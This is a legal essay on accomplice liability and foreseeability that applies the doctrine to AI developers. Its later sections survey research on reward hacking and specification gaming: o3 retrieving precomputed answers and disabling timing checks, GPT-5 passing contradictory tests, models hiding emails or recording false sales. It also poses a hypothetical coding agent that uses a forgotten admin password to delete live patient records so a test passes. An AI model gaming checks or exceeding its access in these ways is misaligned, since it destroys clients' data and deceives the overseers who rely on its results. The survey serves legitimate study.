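The ruling did not free people whose juries had applied the old rule. Counsel (2016), a magazine for barristers, reported that almost 500 people were convicted of murder as accomplices between 2005 and 2013. Most were too late for an ordinary appeal. The Supreme Court said they would need exceptional permission, which the Court of Appeal should grant only for "substantial injustice". A mistake in the law applied at trial would not be enough by itself.

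The Court of Appeal has read this strictly. In *R v Johnson* (2016) it said the main question was whether the change in the law would in fact have made a difference. An applicant who had joined an armed attack would find that very hard to show, while one who had joined a crime not meant to be violent might have a better chance. John Crilly was the first to succeed, in 2018. He had taken part in a burglary in which his companion punched an elderly man, who died.

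*The Usual Suspects*, a 2022 study from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, compared the years before and after the 2016 ruling in *Jogee*. It found no discernible effect on the number of people prosecuted or convicted, although the ruling might have been expected to reduce murder convictions. In 2026 the centre and the charity APPEAL published a longer analysis of Home Office and prosecution data for 2005 to 2024. The centre reported the main result in *The past two decades have seen a sustained rise in multi-defendant homicide* (2026). This rise does not prove that courts ignore *Jogee*, because some of those defendants struck blows themselves, and group violence or charging practice may have changed.

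Better national data exist only for recent years. The Crown Prosecution Service recorded 168 joint enterprise cases of homicide or attempted homicide in 2024-25, according to The Justice Gap's *Six out of 10 joint enterprise defendants are under 25*. The Howard League (2026), a penal reform charity, reported 188 such cases in 2025-26, with 538 defendants, almost one in five of them children. Black people made up 17.7% of the defendants and 4.0% of the population of England and Wales. Because these figures count prosecutions, they do not establish whether juries now convict less readily. The charity noted that they also do not show how many of the children were accomplices.

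By late 2026 reformers had mostly moved on from foresight to other problems. The Howard League complains that the law does not make clear what counts as assistance or encouragement, so people who were only marginally involved, some of whom were not present, are serving life sentences for murder. MP Kim Johnson's bill in the 2023-24 session of Parliament would have required a "significant contribution" to the crime, but did not become law. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies wants separate sentencing for accomplices and a duty on prosecutors to state what each defendant did and intended. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the law of homicide. In the centre's *New report calls for reform of joint enterprise laws* (2026), Helen Mills, a co-author of the report, saw this review as an opportunity because individual appeals can achieve only limited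 change.

### Why Australia and Hong Kong kept the rule

The Australian case began when a man urinated against a fence in a suburb of Adelaide. Residents objected, there was a scuffle with racial insults, and someone punched Joshua Betts in the face. Within about 20 minutes Betts returned with Everard Miller, Wayne Smith, Johnas Presley and perhaps others. Presley had a baseball bat. Betts had a 33-centimetre knife and stabbed a resident, Clifford Hall, to death. A jury convicted all four men of murder. *Jogee* was decided while Miller, Smith and Presley were appealing, and they asked the High Court of Australia to follow it.

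Six of the seven judges refused, but they sent the cases back because the lower court had not properly checked whether the evidence supported the verdicts, given how drunk the men had been.

Part of the disagreement concerns what the accomplice does wrong. The British judges treated him as a helper, whose guilt depends on intending to help. The Australian majority held that people who agree to commit a crime together differ from a mere helper, and that their wrong is to go ahead with it, aware that another crime may follow. Justice Keane took this furthest, regarding the members of a joint enterprise as one another's agents, so that a member who kills a guard is dealing with an obstacle on behalf of them all. He saw little reason to blame an organiser less than the person he sends to do "the dirty work".

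The majority also borrowed an example from J. C. Smith. An accomplice knows that his partner will use a weapon if necessary, says he does not agree to it, and takes part in the crime anyway. If the partner kills someone, the accomplice has not authorised the killing and can hardly be said to have intended it conditionally, so under *Jogee* he is probably not guilty of murder. The judges doubted that he was any less to blame than an accomplice who had silently accepted the risk.

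Their other reasons were more practical. Group crimes are hard to untangle, and often nobody can tell who struck the fatal blow. The defendants had not pointed to any decided case in which the rule had caused an injustice. The judges also thought that if the law needed changing, parliaments should review all of it together. Victoria had already replaced its common law of complicity with a statute, and the criminal codes of Queensland, Western Australia and Tasmania contained an objective test of probable consequences. By Gageler's count, abolishing the foresight rule would have changed the law only in New South Wales and South Australia.

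Gageler would have abolished the foresight rule. He saw no answer to the criticisms that it separates criminal liability from moral blame and that it requires less to convict the accomplice than to convict the killer. Prosecutors had told the court that abolishing the rule would leave a gap in the law. He replied that this "gap" consisted only of people who were not guilty of murder under the older law, many of whom would still be guilty of manslaughter.

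Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal decided *HKSAR v Chan Kam Shing* on 16 December 2016. Chan was a triad member whose boss had ordered an attack on a rival gang with choppers. Other members found some of the rivals and fatally injured the victim before Chan arrived. The court unanimously upheld his murder conviction. Krebs (2017), in *Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal*, sets out the court's three reasons for keeping the foresight rule. The court reasoned that parties to a joint enterprise are "gravely culpable" in their own right, that the rule helps courts deal with fast-moving events in which it is unclear who did what, and that conditional intent, the concept on which *Jogee* relies, creates problems of its own.

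On the Hong Kong view, an accomplice's liability does not derive from the killer's. A participant can therefore be guilty of murder even if the actual killer is acquitted or convicted only of manslaughter, as the judges held in a 2021 appeal that Bernacchi Chambers' *HKSAR v Tsang Cheung Yan* summarises.

### Foresight as evidence or as fault

The Hong Kong court claimed that joining one crime while foreseeing a second is as bad as joining the second. Krebs was not convinced and called this "mere assertion". She found the court's alternative argument better, that someone who foresees a crime and carries on has tacitly authorised it. But that argument fails for an accomplice who foresees a killing and protests, because he has not authorised it. He would be guilty of the killing under the first argument but not under the second.

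The Hong Kong judges had a good point about proof, though. In English law, a person who does not want a result intends it only if he knows it is virtually certain. If courts read conditional intent strictly, jurors must be sure that the accomplice either wanted the killing to happen if things went wrong or regarded it as virtually certain in that event, which prosecutors could seldom prove. If courts read it loosely, jurors can infer intent from almost any degree of foresight, which brings back the old rule as a matter of evidence. The Hong Kong court thought that English courts were already "drifting back" in two 2016 appeals, and Krebs agreed that their understanding of conditional intent was not far from the old foresight test. If she is right, that may be one reason researchers have struggled to find that the change in the law affected convictions.

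The choice would matter more for a developer than it seems to have mattered for gangs. Suppose a company tests a model, reports that it might break into other computers to finish a task, instructs it not to, and releases it. The company is in the position of the protesting accomplice. If foresight is the fault, the company's report is the best evidence against it, and other companies learn not to test, or not to write down what they find. If foresight is only evidence of intent, the report and the precautions that followed may help show that the company never meant to assist a break-in.

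However, neither version applies to the company unless it joined a criminal enterprise. An older Australian case, also called *Miller v The Queen* (1980), shows what happens when the original venture is lawful. Miller regularly drove a friend out to pick up young women. Some came home unharmed, but the friend murdered seven of them, and Miller helped to dispose of the bodies. The jury convicted him of every murder except the first. Looking for partners was not a crime, and the UK Supreme Court observed in *Jogee* that the venture became criminal only once the common purpose included murder as a possibility. A developer's ordinary business would have to become criminal in the same way before either version applied.

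### Canada and the international tribunals

Canada's Criminal Code contains both tests. Under section 21(2), people who form a common intention to carry out an unlawful purpose are parties to a further offence if they "knew or ought to have known" that it would be a probable consequence. In *R v Logan* (1990), a robber shot and severely injured a shop worker, and prosecutors charged his companions with attempted murder. The trial judge told the jury it was enough that the companions ought to have known that someone would probably shoot to kill.

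The Supreme Court of Canada struck out "ought to have known" as unconstitutional, but only for a few crimes with a special stigma, including murder and attempted murder. The Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people from losing their liberty except in accordance with "fundamental justice". The court had already concluded that, for those crimes, this requires subjective foresight by the principal, and it now required the same of an accomplice. It did not accept that an accomplice must always have the same state of mind as the principal, since judges can usually reflect the difference in the sentence. Canadian prosecutors can therefore still use foreseeability against accomplices to robbery or assault.

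International courts have also disagreed. In *Prosecutor v Tadić* (1999), the appeals chamber of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the killing of five men during an attack on a Bosnian village. Nobody could show that Duško Tadić had killed them, but he belonged to the armed group that was driving non-Serbs out of the area. The judges convicted him under what became known as the third form of joint criminal enterprise. This form covers crimes outside the common plan if they were a natural and foreseeable consequence of it (an objective test) and the accused willingly took that risk (a subjective test).

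In 2010 the pre-trial judges of the tribunal for the Khmer Rouge's crimes in Cambodia declined to apply the third form. They examined the post-war cases that *Tadić* had relied on and found too little support for the form in the customary international law of 1975 to 1979, when the crimes took place.

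## How precisely must the crime have been foreseen?

Whether a court uses foresight or foreseeability, it has to decide how closely the crime the accomplice had in mind must match the one that happened. Suppose the lookout's partner, surprised in the dark, kills the householder with a poker. A prosecutor would describe this as violence, which the lookout may well have foreseen. A defence lawyer could describe the same event, just as accurately, as the partner dropping his torch, stumbling into the fireplace and coming up holding a poker, which nobody would have foreseen.

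Almost any event is foreseeable if described broadly enough, and unforeseeable if described in every detail. This is an old complaint in tort law, which covers civil claims for injury and damage. Owen (2009) repeated his earlier view that the "innate vagueness" of foreseeability makes it "virtually meaningless" for deciding how far liability extends in actual cases.

English criminal lawyers have been trying to settle how specifically to describe the crime since at least the 18th century. Hughes and Toulson (2016), in *R v Jogee; Ruddock v The Queen*, quoted the judge Sir Michael Foster, who wrote in 1762 about people who urge others to commit crimes. Foster thought that if the principal knowingly committed a different kind of felony, only the principal was guilty of it. If the principal did in substance what he had been urged to do, and varied only the time, the place or "the manner of execution",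 the person who had urged him was guilty too. Later courts had to work out how to distinguish the substance of a crime from the manner of committing it.

### The type of crime

In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), a man supplied cutting equipment that burglars used to break into a bank. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases*, he admitted foreseeing something illegal but denied knowing the details. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew the type of crime, which the court described as breaking into premises and stealing from them. Knowing of some illegal venture was not enough, but he did not have to know which bank or which night.

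Simester and Stark (2025), in *Overwhelming Supervening Acts*, explain "type" through the legal definition of the offence, so that two crimes are of the same type if they have the same essential elements. Burglary does not depend on which building is entered, so it makes no difference if the burglar enters a different bank from the one the helper had in mind. Robbery is theft with force, so someone who tells a thief where a woman keeps her laptop is not an accomplice to robbery if the thief attacks her for it.

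This reading gives courts a firmer test than a general sense of similarity, but it has odd results. Suppose a man lends a crowbar for a theft, and the borrower uses it to break into the house and beat up the occupant. English law counts both as burglary, and Simester and Stark lean towards treating them as the same type, though they think breaking in to injure someone is plausibly the more serious crime.

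In *R v Maxwell (Note)* (1978), the House of Lords extended the rule to a helper who does not know which of several crimes to expect. James Maxwell belonged to the Ulster Volunteer Force, a banned paramilitary group in Northern Ireland. On 3 January 1976 he followed orders to guide another car to the Crosskeys Inn, a pub with a Catholic owner, and then drove home. Someone from the other car left a pipe bomb in the hallway while 30 to 40 people were in the bar. The owner's son tried to stamp out the burning fuse, then pulled it from the pipe by hand.

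Maxwell told the police, "I knew something was on but nobody told me what it was." But the group was known for shootings and for bombing Catholic-owned pubs, and the courts concluded that he knew the men were going to attack the inn in some such way. Lord Scarman held that an accomplice who leaves the choice of crime to the principal is liable if the principal chooses one from the range the accomplice had in mind.

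A developer that lets an AI system choose how to do a task also leaves a choice open, and its staff may be able to list the bad choices the system could make. However, Maxwell was sure that a violent crime was coming and unsure only about its form, whereas a developer normally expects its system to commit no crime at all on a given task.

Accomplices can sometimes narrow the description themselves. In *R v Calhaem* (1985), the Court of Appeal said that the principal must act within the scope of the accomplice's authority or advice. This limit did not help Calhaem. The man she had allegedly hired apparently decided to fake an attempt on the victim's life, but went berserk and killed the victim when she screamed. The court upheld Calhaem's murder conviction. Simester and Stark take the limit to mean that a woman who makes it clear enough that she wants one particular person dead is not liable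 if the killer deliberately chooses someone else. They are less sure that it protects a person who only supplies a tool, so a developer could not safely rely on a line in its instructions that forbids crime.

### A fundamentally different act

Two attacks can have the same legal elements but differ greatly in how likely they are to kill. Philip English took part in an attack on a police officer, expecting his companion to beat the man with a wooden post. The companion stabbed the officer to death. Prosecutors conceded that English might not have known about the knife. In *R v Powell (Anthony Glassford); R v English (Philip)* (1997), the House of Lords overturned his murder conviction because the stabbing was fundamentally different from the attack he had foreseen. Simester and Stark point out that an accomplice who came within this exception also escaped a manslaughter conviction.

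English juries therefore had to compare weapons. A different weapon was no defence for the accomplice if it was no more dangerous than the one he expected. In a 2009 appeal, youths knew that one of their group had a Stanley knife, a short-bladed tool for cutting carpet and cardboard, but someone killed the victim with another kind of knife. According to the LCCSA's *R v (1) KURTIS YEMOH (2) BR (3) JB (4) MW* (2009), a digest from an association of London solicitors, the Court of Appeal did not consider the difference fundamental. A year later the same court reworded the test, asking whether the killer's act was of an unforeseen kind and "altogether more life-threatening" than what the accomplice had intended or foreseen, according to the Law Gazette's *Causation*.

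In the House of Lords case *R v Rahman (Islamur) and Others* (2008), the defence tried to include the killer's state of mind in the description of the crime that the defendants had to foresee. A group of young men in Leeds, armed with baseball bats, a scaffolding pole and other weapons, chased and attacked Tyrone Clarke, who died from a deep stab wound in the back. Nobody could show that any of the four defendants had stabbed him. They said they had meant at most to cause serious harm, had not known about a knife and had not foreseen that anyone intended to kill. Their lawyers argued that an attack with intent to kill was fundamentally different from an attack with intent to injure.

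The judges upheld the convictions, holding that liability depended on whether the defendants had foreseen the killer's acts, not his precise intention. Either intention is enough for murder in England, so the distinction would not have affected the killer's own guilt. Lord Bingham added that jurors would be close to guessing if they tried to work out what a defendant had foreseen about another man's intentions in a fast-moving fight. According to the New Law Journal's *Criminal law* (2008), an accomplice could still escape liability if the killer suddenly produced a weapon that the accomplice knew nothing about and that was more lethal than any he had contemplated.

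*Jogee* replaced this rule with the narrower one about overwhelming supervening acts, and English courts now describe the crime more broadly. In *R v Grant* (2021), a passenger in a car expected the group to seriously harm two men in an attack on foot. The driver ran them down instead and killed one. The Court of Appeal said that if an accomplice intended the victim to suffer really serious harm, the precise manner of the killing was "by the way". It also assumed that *R v Gamble*, a 1989 case from Northern Ireland, was wrong. The judge in *Gamble* had accepted that men who expected others to shoot the victim in the knees were not accomplices to murder when the others cut his throat.

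Krebs (2022) argues in *Overwhelming Supervening Acts, Fundamental Differences, and Back Again?* that the courts have gone too far. She would hold an accomplice responsible only for acts closely enough linked to the risk he supported. Her view has some appeal in a case like *Gamble*, since people who shoot a man in the knees usually expect him to live.

### The burning rat

Tort law usually requires that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not the manner in which it happened. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (Mississippi, 1949), a young employee was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a small room that had a gas heater with an open flame. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back in. The vapour exploded and killed the employee. Nobody could have predicted the rat's involvement, but the court held the employer liable because a fire or explosion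 is what one would expect from using gasoline near a flame.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) is the leading British example. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded, severely burning one of them. The lower courts rejected his claim because an explosion was unforeseeable. The House of Lords allowed it, reasoning that burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable and that the explosion was only an unexpected way of causing them.

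The rule excludes harm of a different kind. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working and later caught fire. The Privy Council rejected *Re Polemis*, a 1921 English decision that made a careless person pay for the direct results of his carelessness even if they were unforeseeable. The trial judge had found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, but fire was another kind of damage, so they did not have to pay for it.

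The owners of two ships sued over the same fire and won in 1966. The evidence in their case showed that a competent ship's engineer would have realised there was a small but real risk of fire. The Privy Council described the harm as damage by fire in both cases, so the different results came from the evidence. Courts can therefore reach different answers about foreseeability even when the level of description is settled.

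Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, expected courts to apply ordinary tort rules to AI developers. The injury would have to be among the "array of risks" that made the developer's conduct negligent. Kowert thought developers were unlikely to escape liability altogether, though some writers had suggested that a learning system's behaviour might be too unpredictable for them to be held liable.

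How the harm comes about does sometimes matter in tort, particularly when another person causes it deliberately. Kowert describes a 1910 Kentucky case in which a railway company carelessly spilled gasoline in a street and a man set it alight. The court held that the company would be liable if he had carelessly dropped a match while lighting a cigar, but not if he had started the fire on purpose. Courts have since become less willing to treat every deliberate act as unforeseeable.

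A civil court would probably have cared little about the difference between the post and the knife in *English*, because both cause bodily injury. Tort law is mainly about who pays for the harm. A murder conviction is a judgment about how much a person is to blame, and someone who joins a beating is less to blame than someone who joins a stabbing. Describing harm as broadly as tort law does is therefore harder to justify in criminal law.

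### A coding agent deletes a client's records

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. A chain of dental clinics gives it access to a new booking program and tells it to make all the tests pass. The tests are short programs that check whether the booking program works. One test fails because 40,000 old patient records have no phone number. The agent finds an administrator's password in a forgotten settings file, logs into the clinics' live database and deletes those records, and the test then passes.

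Before release, the developer's staff had seen the agent delete failing tests and, once, a folder from another project, which it had no permission to touch. They noted that it might also delete things without permission at a client's site, and released it anyway. They never considered that it might destroy live customer records, but two competitors had already published reports of agents wiping clients' databases, and a reasonable developer would have read them.

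If we assume that deleting data without permission is a crime, that a machine can be its principal, and that prosecutors can prove everything else complicity requires, then the verdict depends on how specifically we describe the crime that had to be foreseen.

| Description of the harm | Foresight test | Foreseeability test |
|---|---|---|
| Some damage to a client | Guilty: the staff saw that this was possible | Guilty: any reasonable developer would have seen it |
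| The agent deletes data without permission | Guilty: the staff had seen it happen and noted the risk | Guilty: the deleted folder was warning enough |
| The agent destroys a client's live customer records | Not guilty: the staff never thought of it | Guilty: the competitors' reports described it |
| The agent finds a forgotten password and deletes 40,000 records because they have no phone numbers | Not guilty | Not guilty: nobody would have predicted this |

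None of the rules in the decided cases uses the broadest description or the most detailed one. Foreseeing "some damage" is like knowing of a general illegal venture, which was not enough in *Bainbridge*, while the forgotten password is as irrelevant as the date of the burglary or the burning rat. The dispute is about the two descriptions in between, which lead to different results under the foresight test.

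If the type of crime is what counts, as in *Bainbridge*, a court would look at the offence. A statute against deleting data without permission probably would not distinguish a stray folder from a patient database, so the developer would be guilty under either test. The range of crimes in *Maxwell* gives the same answer, because unauthorised deletion was on the staff's list of things that might go wrong. (This borrows only the level of description from these cases. English law today also requires an intention to assist the crime, and the staff had none.)

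The developer would do better under the rule from *English*. Defence lawyers would argue that deleting a stray folder and deleting 40,000 patient records are as different as attacking someone with a post and with a knife. Prosecutors would reply that both acts are deletions, just as a Stanley knife and another knife are both knives. The defence has the better argument, because the rule compared how dangerous the acts were, and losing patient records can do far more harm than losing a stray folder.

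In a civil claim for negligence, the clinics would argue that loss of data was the foreseeable kind of harm and that the password was only the manner in which it happened. They would probably win if they could show that releasing the agent in that state was careless.

### Do judges choose the level afterwards?

A sceptic would say that these rules settle little, because a judge can ask about unauthorised deletion to convict the developer or about patient records to acquit. The American Legal Realists, early 20th-century legal scholars, made a similar charge about civil cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that some of them thought judges should weigh policies such as deterrence against the unfairness of surprising a defendant with liability. On this view, a finding of "proximate cause", the legal test of whether a harm is closely enough connected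 to the defendant's conduct, is only a label for the result of that weighing.

Some pairs of cases look inconsistent. A year after *Hughes*, the English Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Co* (1964). A cover slipped into a bath of molten liquid at a factory. A splash might have burned someone nearby, but none did. The heat caused a chemical change in the cover, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. The court treated the eruption as different from a splash and rejected his claim. Yet the boy in *Hughes* had won even though an explosion is different from a lamp setting his clothes on fire. Similarly, a defendant on the facts of *Gamble* could be acquitted of murder in 1989 but would probably be convicted now.

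The usual reply is that a rule's purpose determines how precisely the harm must have been foreseen. In tort, this means asking which risk made the conduct careless. On this approach, a man who hands a loaded gun to a child is not liable if the child drops it and breaks a friend's toe, because the risk that made his conduct careless was that the child might fire it. In *Daniels*, gasoline near a flame was dangerous because it might catch fire, whatever carried the flame to it. *Rahman* fits the same reasoning. The judges did not require foresight of the killer's exact intention, because the definition of murder made it irrelevant.

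Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, show why the reply is weaker than it looks. They discuss a barge that broke loose with nobody on board, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. Whether it was careless to leave the barge unattended depends on the sum of the possible harms, each discounted by its probability. The barge might also have collided with another ship, killed someone, or jammed under a wharf and caused a flood. A precaution can be worth taking because of the total risk, even if no single risk would justify it. A judge who asks which risk made the conduct careless therefore finds many, and still has to decide how finely to distinguish them.

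One way to divide the list is by precaution, since there is little reason to treat two harms as different kinds if the same safeguard would have prevented both. Confining the coding agent to its project folder would have protected both the stray folder and the patient database, which favours the broader description, "deletes data without permission". That description seems right for a civil claim, or for an offence meant mainly to make developers take care.

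Complicity law must also match the conviction to the accomplice's blame, and the precaution test fails to do this. Staff who knowingly risked losing a stray folder are less to blame than staff who knowingly risked losing thousands of patient records, even if the same safeguard was available to both. A rule's purpose can therefore determine how precisely the crime must have been foreseen only after someone has decided whether prevention or blame matters more.

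The sceptic is right about these middle cases, though not about the extremes. Emergent behaviour will often produce middle cases, because developers tend to know the general ways their systems misbehave but not the particular harm that will follow. A legislature could choose the level of description in advance, perhaps by adopting Abungu's proposal to judge by category of harm. Otherwise, lawyers arguing about the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could each pick the description that suited their side.

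## How well can developers predict what their systems will do?

By late 2026 developers had good reason to expect their systems to cheat at some tasks, and could sometimes estimate how often. They were worse at predicting how a system would cheat, and their forecasting methods did not measure how much damage the cheating would do. A court would therefore find plenty of evidence that some unauthorised act was foreseeable, but much less that a specific harm was.

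### How often systems game their objectives

Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers gave a system points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. A simulated robot meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The list put developers on notice that the problem existed, but it cannot show how common such failures are.

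METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later measured how often o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, cheated on tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of tasks. On a set of AI research tasks it cheated more than 43 times as often, or in about 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks it cheated in every run. One possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring program for the research tasks. In one case, METR asked o3 to write a program that would do a calculation quickly. Instead, o3's program retrieved the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and switched off a mechanism needed to time the program properly.

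METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On another task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference. METR thought it had probably failed to detect some cheating, because each of its two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found a way to avoid the detection problem. They took programming tasks that came with automatic tests and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. If the correct answer was 2, for example, the altered test might demand 3. An honest program had to fail, so every pass was a cheat. They did this with short programming problems and with larger software projects, either changing one expected answer or adding a second test that contradicted the first. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 varied enormously:

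| Task and conditions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Short problems, one changed answer | 2.9% |
| Larger projects, one changed answer | 76% |
| Larger projects, contradictory tests | 54% |
| The same, with an option to stop and ask for human help | 9% |
| Short problems, contradictory tests, loose instructions | 92% |
| The same, with strict instructions to stop and report faulty tests | 1% |

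The rate of cheating therefore depends on both the model and the setting. A developer that tested GPT-5 only on the short problems with one changed answer might have concluded that cheating was rare, while its customers could have seen a rate 26 times higher. The effect of precautions varied just as much. Strict instructions nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating on short problems, but o3 still cheated on a third of them. On the larger projects, the same instructions only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but it also made the models worse at the ordinary versions of the tasks.

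Models also game their objectives in tasks that do not involve code. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes tests in eight settings, five of which did not involve programming. In one, a model sorting a user's emails could hide a message that recommended a better email assistant. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording sales that did not count. Every leading model tested gamed its objective at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often and Anthropic's Claude models least often.

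Developers commonly train models to reason by rewarding them for solving problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. To look for a cause of gaming, the researchers compared four pairs of models from before and after such training and found that it raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. A developer that uses this training therefore has reason to expect more gaming, including on tasks unlike those in the training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that Anthropic had already attributed some of Claude Sonnet 3.7's cheating on programming problems to rewards it received in training.

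Most of these models are now old, but newer ones still cheat. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, reports that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a September review, found that exploits were becoming more complex and involving more steps. It also found that agents sometimes ignored instructions not to cheat even while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning. If a developer of coding agents claimed in 2026 that it had never thought of specification gaming, the claim would be hard to believe.

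### When a new ability will appear

A system can break into a computer only if it has the skill, so developers also need to know which skills a new model will have. They have sometimes misread the evidence. In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the model's design or training objective might be to blame and suggested trying a different design. Wei and colleagues recount that a larger model, Google's PaLM, later passed the test with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design.

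Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), using arithmetic problems and the GPT-3 family of models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps disappeared. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models got whole answers right more often than chance would predict. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred-question test, and researchers may conclude that it lacks the ability.

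Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of its 39 preferred scoring methods. One required an exact match with the right answer. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gave credit only if the model rated the right answer most likely. The multiple-choice result weakens the argument Wei and colleagues based on jumps in classification tasks. A model's confidence in the right answer can rise for a long time before that answer becomes its first choice, and only then does the score jump. When they scored the confidence itself, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

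Not every jump comes from the scoring method. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a task that requires a model to follow a chain of references through a text. Today's language models process text through a stack of layers, and a model with too few layers cannot solve the task at a given level of difficulty, however it is scored.

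Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a developer benefits only if it knows in advance which ability to measure. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a break-in. With a 50% chance at each step, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60% of the time. A developer that tests only complete break-ins may see no sign of the ability until the model nearly has it, while one that scores each step can see the model improving. Developers can do this for hacking because it is an obvious risk, but they can't score the steps of an ability that nobody has listed.

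Developers can predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the computing power used to train it. Wei and colleagues cite loss curves that hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Particular abilities are harder to predict, and Schaeffer and others asked why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), forecasts of performance on tasks remain noisier than forecasts of loss, although researchers have had good results under controlled conditions. Later training can also change what a model can do, and a forecast based on the computing power used for the initial training may miss that change.

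The best result so far concerns one small ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted when individual training runs would produce an "induction head", a component that lets a model continue a pattern it has already seen in a text. The researchers fixed their method in advance, did not look at the outcomes until the forecasts were in, and passed the test they had set. They did not count earlier warning signs that lacked these safeguards as forecasts. However, they already knew which ability to look for and what precedes it inside the model.

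An ability can also surface after training ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, which models suddenly did better once users told them to work step by step. It notes that experts still disagree about how unpredictable these sudden improvements are. A developer may therefore test a model carefully and still miss a dangerous ability that a user later brings out with a better prompt.

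### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a kind of behaviour that was harder to predict. They fine-tuned finished language models, which means they trained them further, on a narrow set of examples of computer code with security flaws. Afterwards the models sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

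Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) describes a survey in which AI safety experts failed to predict the broader effects of narrow harmful training. If this second-hand account is right, those effects were probably legally unforeseeable before 2025, since a court would hardly expect a reasonable developer to know more than the specialists. Since then, any developer that fine-tunes models has had published warnings.

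Researchers still disagree about how strong the effect is. A reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about follow-up experiments, objected that the most striking original results depended on hand-picked questions or on making the test resemble the training. In the cleaner tests, one open model gave misaligned answers only 4% to 6% of the time. But *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports higher rates. After fine-tuning on narrow material about medicine, finance and sports, models answered 168 questions from outside those subjects eight times each, and 27% to 35% of the answers were misaligned.

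Models may become misaligned without harmful training material. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports fine-tuning models on two sets of harmless preferences, aesthetic and scatological. About 5.9% and 4.5% of the models' coherent answers, respectively, then counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study of models trained on deliberately bad code. A developer could remove every malicious example from its training data and still see misaligned answers at a similar rate.

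Small details of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples initially seemed to undo the damage almost at once, but traces most of this apparent recovery to differences in the length of the answers. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) is broader, covering eight models and thirteen sets of training data. Susceptibility varied widely and had no clear relationship to model size. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways, and a low overall rate could hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. A developer that knows about emergent misalignment can therefore foresee that narrow training might change a model's conduct in other areas, but would have trouble predicting how.

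Developers' ability to predict may improve. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before any narrow training, and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. If developers can turn this into a routine check, courts may expect a reasonable developer to run it. The foreseeability standard would then rise as methods improve, even for a company that ignores them.

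### Rare behaviour in a million runs

Many harmful behaviours are so rare that ordinary testing misses them. Suppose a coding agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying a client's data each time somebody uses it. If the developer tries it 1,000 times before release, the chance of seeing this even once is about 1%. Customers then use it a million times. The chance of at least one incident is 1 minus the chance that every run goes well:

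1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 0.000045 ≈ 99.995%

On average there would be ten incidents. The developer would need about 300,000 test runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such incident.

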